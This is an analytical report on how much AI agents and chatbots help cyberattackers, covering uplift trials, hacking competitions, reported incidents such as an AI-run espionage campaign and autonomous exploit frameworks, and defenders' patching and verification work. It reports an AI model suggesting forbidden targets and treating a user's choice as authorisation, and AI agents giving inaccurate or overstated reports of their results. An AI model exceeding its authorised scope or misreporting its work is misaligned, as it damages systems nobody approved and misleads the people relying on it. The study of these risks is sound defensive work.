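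A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the uplift was zero, which matters particularly for the harder chains. Even if none of 40 people with a chatbot had finished one, their true success rate could have been as high as 7 per cent, or 700 successes among 10,000 would-be attackers. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not let most people complete a difficult attack, but they may still have helped a small minority.

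### The same challenges, attempted by an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. The retest by Sperisen and colleagues followed four weeks later. In it, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

However, the retest measured only what the agent could do, and had no human participants, random assignment or control group. The uplift for novices also depends on how they would use the agent.

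If 70 per cent of novices could install the agent and point it at a target, and it then always succeeded, the uplift would be nearly 70 percentage points on a chain that almost nobody finishes without AI. If only 20 per cent could manage the setup, the uplift would be nearly 20 points, which would still be a big change on the harder chains. Both percentages are invented to show the possible size of the effect.

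The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from a machine whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

Sperisen and colleagues think challenges like these may soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best agents. Like UK AISI, they want tests with active defenders. Agents have improved considerably since then, as the Zero Energy result showed.

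### Experienced testers with an agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a trial of penetration testing, in which a company authorises people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. They recruited 40 people with experience of this work and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by amount of experience. They then randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to the agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any LLM.

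Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network. Only its outer part was reachable from the internet, and the office, operations and core sections lay behind it. Participants received a starting address and a list of what they were allowed to attack, but no description of the network. Experts checked the findings in participants' reports and gave each valid one 1 to 8 points, depending on its severity.

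| Result | 20 people with the LLM | 20 people without | LLM alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score, average | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Obtained a finding inside the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the authorised scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the LLM had both more findings and a higher score. Chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand trials. The extra model fees were low, at around $7.50 per participant, or about 5 per cent of what participants earned.

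The number of findings matters more to a company that wants to fix its weaknesses than to an attacker, who may need only one way in. For an attacker, the share of people who reached the internal network is more relevant. It was 65 per cent with the LLM and 15 per cent without, a difference of 50 points, with a margin of about 26 points by the same type of calculation as before. Even at the low end, the gain would be 24 points. Because the effect was so large, this small trial is much more convincing than RAND's larger one.

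The result is limited because Yu and colleagues used one network and one AI system, and no security team tried to stop the participants. The participants without an LLM may also have been missing a tool they normally relied on. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used LLM-based tools for this work in the past year. If the control group had similar habits, they may have done worse than people who had never used such tools.

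### What people added to the agent

The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with the LLM. The group without the LLM also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the LLM found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

The LLM raised the typical result a lot, but it seems to have narrowed the range of things people tried. Of the 13 people with the LLM who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same web application. Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway, where nobody with the LLM succeeded.

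The agent working alone collected 22 findings, but it kept investigating one application in the outer part of the network and never reached an internal machine. One participant's agent stalled on the same application, then got inside after the participant told it to try another. A second participant rejected the model's conclusion that it had run out of options, and the agent later found a way in. A third participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

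Yu and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs together can get further than either alone. The examples support this, but the comparison with the autonomous agent is weak because the agent was run only once. Seven of the 20 people with the LLM also failed to reach the internal network. If the agent had the same 65 per cent chance of getting in, a single run would fail about a third of the time. Twenty autonomous runs would have been a much fairer comparison.

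Experts also had to check almost three times as many findings from people with the LLM (411) as from people without it (139). They rejected a moderately higher share of the AI-assisted findings, about 26 per cent compared with about 19 per cent. Some of the AI-assisted reports overstated the test results or named the wrong machine.

Attacks on forbidden targets increased much more. The people with the LLM made 505 attempts outside the authorised scope, compared with eight by the others. Four people made 87 per cent of the 505 attempts, but even excluding them and their matched partners, 11 of 16 people with the LLM went outside the scope at least once, compared with two of 16 without it. In one case, the model suggested a forbidden network as an option, the participant selected it, and the model treated the selection as permission. This is a serious problem for professional testers, who could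 damage systems they had no right to touch. Criminals have no authorised scope, so the extra activity is a disadvantage to them only if it attracts attention.

### A competition in which teams chose for themselves

Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, ran a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams that did not use AI. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the teams without AI. The AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times as high.

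Teams chose whether to register as AI or human teams, so the two groups may have differed before the contest began. Setting up an agent takes some effort, which may have discouraged casual entrants from registering as AI teams. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, so the 3.2 figure probably reflects a difference in commitment as well as the effect of AI. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* nevertheless presents the contest as evidence of how AI "changes performance".

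Hack The Box's 2026 competition suggests that skill also affects whether teams use AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while most of the teams that might have needed help did not. Pogorelec points out that a team's high rank does not show that AI put it there. If strong teams were already more likely to choose AI in November 2025, NeuroGrid's figures overstate how much AI helped.

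Among the top 5 per cent of teams, the AI teams' advantage fell to 1.69 times. This may be closer to the real effect, because this group presumably included few casual entrants, but it still compares teams that chose for themselves whether to use AI. If the top 5 per cent was taken separately for each type of team, the figure also compares only six AI teams with 48 human ones.

The best of 958 human teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of 120 AI teams solved 32. This is poor evidence that top experts work better without AI, because the best team would usually come from the larger group even if AI made no difference.

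Two accounts of the competition seem to disagree about which teams gained most from AI. Help Net Security reports that the AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The accounts may differ because they use different measures. Weaker teams had the larger advantage in challenges solved, while the best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, even though AI teams as a whole were slightly slower than human ones.

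### Why the results differ

| Test | People | Form of AI | Who decided who used AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 62 employees | Chatbot | Everyone used it second | No clear gain |
| RAND, September 2025 to January 2026 | 157 novices and technically trained people | Chatbots | Chance | Possible gain on the easiest chain |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 1,078 teams | Agents | The teams | Much higher solve rate |
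| RAND's retest, 2026 | None | Agent | – | Every challenge solved |
| Yu and colleagues' trial, 2026 | 40 experienced testers | Agent | Chance, within pairs | Large gain |

AI helped attackers only a little in the two chatbot trials but a lot in all three tests with agents. Models also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so the difference could be due to better models, to letting the model act for itself, or to both. No trial has separated these causes by giving some people a chatbot and others an agent that runs on the same model.

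NeuroGrid took place while RAND's trial was still running, so its teams could not have used models much newer than the best ones in RAND's trial. Yet the teams with agents did far better than those without, which suggests that the form of access mattered, apart from how new the models were. This evidence is weak because the teams chose for themselves whether to use agents and the challenges were different.

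Differences in task difficulty may explain why the trials' results differ on how much AI helps skilled people. Meta's challenges were among the easiest on Hack The Box's platform, and RAND's 5-point gain for trained people came from its easiest chain. People who would probably succeed without AI have little room to improve. The network in Yu and colleagues' trial was much harder to break into. Only 15 per cent of experienced testers got inside it without an LLM, which left plenty of room for AI to help even skilled people.

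Who gains most also depends on how capable the agent is. When an agent gets stuck, as it did in that trial, a skilled person can recognise the problem and redirect it, so experts may gain a lot. The user's skill hardly affects the result when the agent can finish the whole task alone, as in RAND's retest or on Zero Energy, so the least skilled gain the most in those cases. As agents improve, they should be able to finish more tasks alone.

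None of these studies is a randomised trial in which novices use an agent, which would be the most informative test of how AI affects new attackers. Such a trial might not need to be large. If 10 per cent of novices succeeded without AI and 60 per cent with an agent, about a dozen people in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

The harder problem is keeping such a trial up to date. A benchmark can be rerun on a new model in a day, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. RAND took about four months to run its trial and another four to publish it, and by then the models were out of date. People's ability to use AI also changes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months learning to use it.

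## What the record of real attacks shows

Real attacks have defenders, victims and consequences, which most of the trials lacked. But attackers rarely say that they used AI, so investigators have to infer it from the evidence left behind.

### How investigators tell that an attacker used AI

The best evidence often comes from the company that runs the model, because its logs show what the attacker asked for and when. Anthropic and Google have uncovered many cases this way. But each company sees only its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no logs with anyone else. Logs also show requests more clearly than results, so a company may know that its model wrote a script but not whether the script worked on a victim.

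Attackers sometimes leave their conversations with AI models where others can find them. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. Affiliates carry out attacks with a group's ransomware, usually for a share of the ransom. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of the software that encrypts victims' files. Finding the chats alongside stolen credentials is strong evidence that these criminals used AI. But such evidence comes only from criminals who failed to secure their own servers, and more careful groups may use AI differently.

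Malware that calls a model is also clear evidence of AI use, because the program contains the instructions for the model, but it doesn't show that the model helped much. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state group used in Ukraine, is a confirmed case. The security company CrowdStrike, which calls it LameHug, concluded that it "did not demonstrate a meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication", according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026).

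The weakest common method is to infer AI use from code style, as Google partly did with the criminals' zero-day exploit in May. An attacker can quickly delete the tell-tale comments, and style will become less informative as more programmers write code with AI.

### A public ledger of 289 attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The security writer Miessler (2026) explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the list began as an attempt to find out how much attackers actually use AI. Miessler is sure that the list has errors and omissions, and invites corrections.

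| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Each attack has a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. "Confirmed" means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was involved and has evidence such as logs, recovered prompts or a recording. "Strong" means that a credible security company or agency has inferred AI involvement, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence and attackers' boasts. The grade is confirmed for 146 attacks, strong for 110 and suspected for 33.

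The grades don't measure how much AI contributed. The Arup fraud and KnowBe4's fake employee are both graded as confirmed, but fake colleagues on a video call were central to the Arup fraud, while the known use of AI in the KnowBe4 case was an altered photograph. The list also includes failures. Four of the 27 entries for 2024 are labelled as attempts, all of them impersonations of company chiefs.

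Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks. Another 201 have one publisher, and 31 are known only through an incident database. News stories that repeat the same research don't count as independent. For example, ITPro and *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) both covered the theft that took under six hours, but both relied on Google. A single publisher may well be right, but an AI company is often the only one with the logs, and outsiders can't check them. Publishers also have commercial interests, since security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe and AI companies want to show that they catch misuse.

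### More attacks or more reports?

The number of reported attacks more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, with six weeks of 2026 still to come. An attack gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and publishes an account, so the count can rise when any of these becomes more common, even if the number of attacks using AI stays the same. For example, if attackers had used AI in 10,000 attacks each year, and 0.8 per cent of them had led to a published report in 2025 and 1.77 per cent in 2026, the list would show 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026.

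Reports also come in batches. All five entries for February 2024 are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed them together, so the sudden rise that month doesn't mean the groups all started using ChatGPT then.

Other counts have similar problems. CrowdStrike reported an 89 per cent increase in 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", a category that may include attacks made without AI. If two groups each carry out 100 attacks a year and only one uses AI, the count is 100. If the other group then starts using a chatbot to translate emails, the count doubles to 200, even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed.

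The label "AI-assisted" may eventually stop being useful. Google's researchers warn that defenders should expect AI to play some part in future attacks because so many groups have adopted it, according to *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026). Once nearly every attacker uses AI for something, the count of AI-assisted attacks will be close to the count of all attacks, and readers will learn almost nothing from it about how much AI helps attackers.

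The change in what AI does is more convincing than the change in the total. Attacks in which AI only assisted a person rose by about half, from 67 in 2025 to 98 in 2026, while those in which it did attack work itself rose sixfold, from 13 to 79. Some of that difference could arise because autonomous agents are now more newsworthy than AI-written phishing emails. But the timing fits the laboratory results, since leading models were still largely failing to attack simulated networks unaided in the Incalmo tests. The ledger classes 67 of the second group's 92 attacks over both years as semi-autonomous, meaning people shared the work, and 25 as run by AI alone.

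Counts that don't depend on recognising AI avoid some of these problems. Google found 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. If eight were still normal and the exploits appeared independently of one another, a month with at least 22 would happen by chance about once in 30,000 months. Something had probably changed, but it may only be that defenders had become better at finding such exploits. The count also doesn't show who used AI.

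Google also found that disclosed flaws and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August. Many exploits are never used against a victim, so this need not conflict with reports that attacks had not risen to match the surge in patches. Google's analysts complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", which waste defenders' time.

### From deceiving people to attacking systems

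The early cases match what Yao and colleagues expected in 2023. Judging by the ledger's short labels, 19 of the 32 attacks from 2023 and 2024 relied on deceiving people, mostly with cloned voices and faces. Four involved malware written with AI, which belongs to the software layer. In seven, state-linked groups used ChatGPT for advice, often on work at several layers, and in two, the attackers stole access to other people's AI accounts. None of the labels mentions a chip or a kernel.

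In most of the main cases of autumn 2026, AI agents attacked websites, online services and the networks behind them. Attacks on users no longer dominate the most serious reports. This doesn't show that AI-assisted fraud has declined, because victims may never report it or realise that AI played a part.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected.

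Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If staff time limits such a group, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. The methods were mostly familiar, and the agent relied on ordinary open-source security tools more than on new malware.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

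Anthropic could see in unusual detail from its logs how the work was divided, but outsiders could not check the percentages. Some security researchers criticised the company for not publishing technical traces that other defenders could look for. The 80 to 90 per cent figure also measures the share of the work done by AI, not how much AI added to what the attackers could already do. A well-funded state can hire people to do the same work, and may have used AI because it was faster or cheaper.

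### Agents in the autumn of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, as Martin reported. By November several governments and companies were describing attacks by AI agents.

On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group said that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the main evidence, an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent that was connected to several AI models. According to Google, the system could turn a newly released patch into a working attack on a web application without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French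 media, entertainment and education websites.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the evidence in Markovic's account supports. Google's "first" referred to finding and exploiting flaws, which is only part of an attack. A person still had to build the system and presumably chose its targets. The server also held conventional attack scripts, and some of the data may have been stolen with those. The system is called a "pilot" in one comment, which suggests that the operator was still testing it. The find is good evidence that criminals have automated the break-in, but not that they have automated everything from choosing a victim to making money.

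Google also saw criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using open-source agentic frameworks. One China-linked group was building its own framework, probably for espionage. This matters for the record of attacks because investigators can't download a private framework to learn what traces it leaves. Miessler counts 26 attacker groups that have used a total of 14 open-source frameworks in real operations. Seven of those frameworks are linked to confirmed breaches.

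ARTEX has drawn more attention than any other framework. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Martin writes that ARTEX was "reportedly" behind an intrusion that compromised the European Commission in October. If so, agents can get into a major public institution as well as neglected small websites. But a second-hand attribution by itself would get only the ledger's lowest grade, and how serious the case is depends on what the intruders reached.

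IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a single Chinese-speaking hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. A campaign of this size by one person would be a clear example of volume uplift, the increase in attack numbers that Murray and colleagues described. But this report also calls for caution, because a breach can mean anything from a defaced page to the theft of every customer's records.

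### Switzerland and Italy

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into two of them. The agency reported no major disruption and did not name the victims. Nobody has identified the attackers.

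Four out of five probably overstates the agents' success rate, because the organisations came forward voluntarily, and one that has suffered a break-in is more likely to notice and report it than one whose defences held. For example, suppose agents try 1,000 companies and get into 20. If a fifth of the victims report the attack but only one of the other 980 companies does, the agency hears of five attacks, four of them successful, even though the true success rate is 2 per cent. The agency's figures were also still changing. Its first notice, two days before its director gave the total of five, said that the agents had compromised the victim in every known case.

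The Swiss notice also gives a first indication of how agents cope when defences respond, which the tests of AI on simulated networks left out. According to the agency, the agents switch to another method, which leaves companies much less time to detect and stop them. One of the five attacks failed, so switching methods doesn't always work. The agency added that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but most of them may have few users.

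Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, described larger campaigns in the same week. According to The Hacker News' summary, the team observed autonomous agents breaking into "a large number of systems within a few hours". The agents worked in parallel without human input, adapted within seconds, and combined software flaws with careless settings and stolen credentials. Because the team saw the attacks first-hand, this is some of the best evidence that agents increase the number of victims and not only the number of attempts. It would be more useful with a count of the systems.

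### Old weaknesses and a lot of noise

The title of a 24 November post by Britain's NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is a fair summary of these cases. In the attacks the NCSC saw, some agents got in because a developer had left a password or key in published code, or because a service had a default login or none. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents. Some temporarily lost online services, while in others the attackers gained access that agents could use to continue the attack.

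For now, the traces these agents leave help defenders. Google's analysts noted that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch. This is compatible with the Italian bulletin's warning that each action looks like normal traffic, because many such actions can still stand out together. Thousands of requests from an unfamiliar address in a few minutes should attract attention, even though one failed login does not. CSIRT Italia therefore advises defenders to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen.

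Google shares the NCSC's concern that later frameworks may be stealthier. If they are, reported attacks could fall while actual attacks rise.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

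People disagree about how much AI contributed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to the victim, Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's argument fits the group's history. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and investigators did not describe AI as a significant part of that theft. A group that could already steal on this scale may not have needed AI.

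A hijacked tool can still help attackers. If this one could reach only what an ordinary employee's account could, the attackers might have hijacked an account instead, and the tool would have been almost no help. The theft might have failed without the tool if it had wider access or could act before anyone had time to object. Published reports don't show which was true. The case is better evidence of the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems than of what attackers gain from their own models.

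### Attacks and losses

Estimates of losses from AI attacks depend heavily on whether they include the Binance theft. It was about seven times as large as the $893 million in losses for all of 2025 that victims of online crime told the FBI were connected with AI. Anyone who counts the theft as an AI attack will conclude that losses rose sharply in 2026, while anyone who agrees with Segal may see a much smaller change.

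The number of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If 288 attacks cost $1 million each and one cost $6.3 billion, the single attack would account for 96 per cent of the total. Doubling the number of smaller attacks would raise the total by about 4 per cent.

The financial cost of many of the autumn's cases is also hard to estimate. The Swiss attacks caused no major disruption, but a foothold in a power or water company could become very expensive later. A victim of espionage still has its data and may never learn what the attacker did with it. A few hours without a website costs an online shop far more than it costs a small engineering firm.

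The best public figures on losses cover fraud, and no comparable total seems to exist for break-ins by AI agents. To estimate what AI added, investigators would need to compare similar organisations before and after agents became common, and count all successful attacks, including those in which no one had noticed AI.

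## Whether defenders and access limits cancel the gain

Counts of successful attacks leave out the attacks that defenders prevented by using AI to fix the flaw first. Enough prevented attacks could cancel out what attackers have gained from AI. AI companies also try to keep their strongest models away from attackers, which could help defenders further.

### Why defenders might come out ahead

A program's developers have its source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can fix a flaw for every user with one update. An attacker who finds the same flaw has to keep it secret, because it loses much of its value once someone else reports it.

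Models have made secret source code less of an advantage, but developers still benefit from searching for flaws before attackers do. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a developer who searches each version before releasing it can remove many of the flaws an attacker's model would have found.

Large software companies have already fixed far more flaws this way. Anthropic reported that after the security company Palo Alto Networks got early access to Mythos Preview, one of its releases contained over five times as many patches as usual. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Each update contains many fixes, so customers did not have to install each fix separately.

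But a fix protects nobody until someone has written, tested and installed it, and AI has sped up these steps much less than it has sped up the search for flaws. A hospital may need to check that an update won't disrupt its equipment, and some old devices no longer have a maker to write updates.

### Twice as many flaws

By mid-November 2026, software makers and researchers worldwide had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

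If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. The actual increase seems to have been smaller, because the share was higher in 2025. Cisco Talos counted 48,196 vulnerabilities published that year, and the security firm VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884, some of them published in earlier years.

| Period | Flaws recorded | Exploited, as a share of flaws recorded | Flaws newly exploited |
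|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if the share had been 1.4% | 48,196 | 1.4% | about 675 |
| 2025, actual | 48,196 | 1.8% | 884 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 100,000 | 1.4% | about 1,400 |

If the 2026 share was calculated in the same way, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by about 58 per cent, with six weeks of the year left. A security team that checks whether each flaw affects its company would have gone from checking about 17 a week to 31. The number of victims may have risen faster or slower than the number of flaws, because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

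Exploitation grew more slowly in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly review (Garrity, 2026), counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped and that the impact so far was "real but modest".

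However, most of the year's flaws were published after that review. Its figures imply that about 35,000 were published by the end of June, so roughly 65,000 must have followed in the next four and a half months. Attackers may also first exploit a flaw long after it is published. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025. More than half of the 884 flaws newly exploited that year must therefore have been older, and many of the victims could presumably have installed a fix.

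Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that installs fixes within a week is still ahead of most attackers. But for 23 per cent of the exploited flaws, attacks had started by the day of publication, so even the fastest company might have been too late. That share was down from 29 per cent in 2025, so attackers were not yet relying more on zero-days.

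### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported.

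The software's maintainers then have to write the fixes. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures from May, which can be used to measure the maintainers' progress.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

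Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over this period, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In a critical review of Anthropic's ledger, VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic does. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The total is almost the same as Anthropic's, so they disagree about how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic counts every patch it knows of, including those from maintainers who never replied to its report.

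Some of the backlog is not dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without outside review, and warns that they may include false alarms. In an earlier count, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. It also cited the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, who found one real vulnerability in five reports. If only one in five of the unpatched reports were real, about 900 flaws would still need fixing.

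False alarms also take up maintainers' time. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team that protects the programming language PHP, describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict.

### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. The emergency involved two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server over the internet.

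*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit found one of the critical PHP bugs in 2024. At the time, the security team knew of no way to use it to take over a server. Every possible fix risked slowing PHP down or breaking existing software, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, after reviewers had used AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. The reports made the full danger clear, and the security team made fixing the flaws its top priority. They also support the idea that people with similar tools find similar flaws. If so, searching first helps defenders, but a slow fix is dangerous because attackers may find the same flaws.

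The fix took ten weeks. On 17 October, four days before the fix was released, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, moved the announcement forward by a day to 21 October. That morning the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it to its own customers, giving attackers a chance to study it before other users could install it.

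Owners took hundreds of websites offline that day. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked. Japanese banks went offline anyway. Even failed attacks can be expensive if people have to shut down services to protect themselves.

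The first confirmed successes were against researchers' decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on a server set up to make them easy. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a record kept by the internet-monitoring company GreyNoise, dates the first success against the company's own decoys to 28 October, a week after the fix.

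The security company Dream made a more serious claim, that a suspected Chinese group had used the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to gain full control of servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number of servers at 25 and calls the exploit AI-assisted. This is one company's account, and such claims can change quickly. Palo Alto Networks had already withdrawn a statement linking the PHP flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

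OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). That seems right as far as anyone knows, although human auditors had already found one of the flaws in 2024. The AI-assisted reports gave defenders more than nine weeks before the first known attack attempt. The team spent most of that time designing a fix that would not break other software, which it had already failed to do once.

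Owners who installed the fix within a few days avoided almost all the known successful attacks. But at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses identified as using PHP, about 15 per cent, were running versions too old to receive it. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works reliably on ordinary servers. If so, unpatched systems have been safe partly because such an exploit is hard to write, and attackers may eventually write one.

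### Proofs that cover every input

A patch removes one flaw, but next year's model may find another in the same program. A mathematical proof can give longer-lasting protection because it covers every input, which testing can't do, since even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

In formal verification, programmers state exactly what their code must never do, such as write outside its reserved memory, and then prove that it never does. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. The work used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

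In October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to fix flaws it had found, because faulty code can't be proved safe. This is some of the best evidence that AI can give defenders a lasting gain, because even a better model can't help an attacker carry out a type of attack that has been proved impossible.

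The guarantees are narrow, however. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show only that test programs doing one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof about memory also won't prevent mistakes in a program's logic or stop an intruder from logging in with a stolen password.

Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code, although AI could reduce that to little work. The 123 libraries are few compared with the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic has reported flaws. Proofs may eventually protect the most widely shared code, but they did little for the companies that agents were attacking that autumn.

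### Safer software or faster attacks?

Garrity thinks that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to benefit attackers more, at least in the short term. They disagree partly because they are discussing different stages of defence. Garrity is writing about finding flaws in software, where a mistaken report wastes an hour of somebody's time, while Chismon is concerned with defending a working network, where mistakes do far more harm.

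Both views could be right, because developers may be removing flaws faster than attackers can use them, while the organisations that run the software respond more slowly than an agent attacks. The PHP case fits this explanation. The maintainers had a fix before attackers had a reliable exploit, but many servers will probably never receive the fix. The NCSC's view that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen also fits, since many organisations do not use the defences that already exist.

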